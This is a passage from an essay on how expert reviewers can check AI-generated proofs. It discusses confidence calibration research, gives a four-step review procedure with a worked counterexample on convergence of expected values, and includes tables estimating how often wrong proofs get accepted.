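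### Correcting the reviewer's own confidence

The remaining approach is to correct people's confidence in their own answers just before they see the AI's advice. In *Are You Really Sure?*, Ma and colleagues (2024) tried several ways of doing this, such as asking people to think of reasons their answer might be wrong and showing them how well their confidence had matched their accuracy. They reported that people relied on the AI more rationally in some respects. The participants were not specialists reviewing work in their own field.

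Applying this to experts calls for caution, because someone who becomes less sure of her answer is likely to rely more on the AI, which helps only where the AI is more accurate than she is. In the conversations that Jones and colleagues pooled, less confident people gave way more often, especially when their own answer was right. If confidence itself caused the difference, lowering it from 90% to 50% would increase wrong acceptance by 22 points and useful correction by only 6.

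Those participants faced an LLM that argued equally hard for right and wrong answers, which a normal system doesn't do on purpose. Still, the results suggest that lowering a reviewer's confidence in her answer can make her easier to mislead unless she also becomes less confident in her checking. An overconfident reviewer who learns that she is often wrong on hard theorems should check more or pass the proof on, rather than conclude that the AI is probably right.

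### One procedure, step by step

These results suggest a procedure for a single AI argument. Take the mathematician from the opening example, who has to judge an AI proof.

1. Before reading the proof, she writes down whether she thinks the theorem is true and how sure she is. She doesn't show this to the AI system.
2. After one reading, she writes down the chance that she would find an error if the proof contained one, in the time she has.
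3. She picks the step that she thinks is hardest and tests it without using the AI's text.
4. If she can't test that step or any other that the conclusion depends on, she declines to give a verdict and says which step stopped her.

Her editor most needs the second figure. Suppose 40% of such proofs are wrong, and she never sees an error in a sound one. If she would find the error in half of the wrong proofs, she would pass 80 of every 100 proofs, and 20 of those 80 would be wrong, so a proof she passes has a 25% chance of being wrong. If she would find the error in 90% of the wrong proofs, the chance is 6%. If she says 90% when the truth is 50%, an editor who believes her will underestimate the chance that the proof is wrong by a factor of four.

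Suppose the proof has a sequence of random quantities that converges to zero, and it makes the natural-looking inference that their expected values must converge to zero too. She tests this step with an example in which the nth quantity equals n² with probability 1/n², and zero otherwise. These probabilities add up to a finite total, so with probability 1 only finitely many of the quantities differ from zero, and the sequence converges to zero. But each quantity has an expected value of n² × 1/n² = 1, so the expected values do not. The step is therefore invalid unless the proof supplies an extra condition, such as a fixed limit on how large the quantities can be. She can now look for that condition, which is a much narrower task than judging whether the page seems right.

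If one step of a ten-step proof is wrong, a reviewer who tests one step at random will find the flaw at most one time in ten. The step with the least detail is a better place to start, because the AI solutions in the second First Proof round tended to rush the hardest steps. The test also has to be independent of the AI's own text, because the physicians who checked CORA's cited passages often thought the passages gave support when they didn't.

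The next table continues the example with 100 proofs, 60 of them sound. It assumes that one proof in five has a key step she can't test, that a test finds half of the errors her reading missed, and that a test never rejects a sound proof.

| What she does | Sound proofs accepted | Wrong proofs accepted | Share of accepted proofs that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads only | 60 | 20 | 25% |
| Tests a step where she can, accepts the rest | 60 | 12 | 17% |
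| Tests a step where she can, declines the rest | 48 | 8 | 14% |

On these numbers, testing accounts for most of the reduction in wrong acceptances. Declining the proofs she can't test looks less worthwhile, because it removes 4 wrong proofs and holds up 12 sound ones. But the table assumes that the proofs she can't test are no more likely to be wrong than the others. They probably are more likely to be wrong, because her reading would catch less at the edge of her competence. If 10 of the 20 wrong proofs that survive her reading were among those she can't test, declining would remove 10 wrong proofs for the same 12 sound ones. The share of accepted proofs that are wrong would then fall from 20% to 9%.

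Nobody has tested the whole procedure. The evidence for its parts is uneven:

| Part of the procedure | Tried on experts | Tried on lay people |
|---|---|---|
| Answering first | Yes: no clear overall gain or loss among physicians, and no planted errors | Yes: wrong advice followed 48% of the time instead of 64% |
| Rating one's checking before a verdict | No | No |
| Testing one step independently | Only a related task, judging the AI's sources, which physicians often did badly | Only indirectly, through explanations that were easy to check |
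| Declining when no step can be tested | No | Only the option to decline, which people with AI advice rarely used |

The last row is the most worrying for the procedure, since even paying people to be careful did little to make them decline in the film-trivia experiments. The difference is that under the rule above, reviewers decline when a step is untested, not when they feel ignorant, a feeling that a fluent proof may already have removed. Busy reviewers may still not apply the rule honestly. An editor can make honest use easier by asking each reviewer to name the step she tested and say in a line how she tested it, since a blank there is harder to overlook than a confident verdict.
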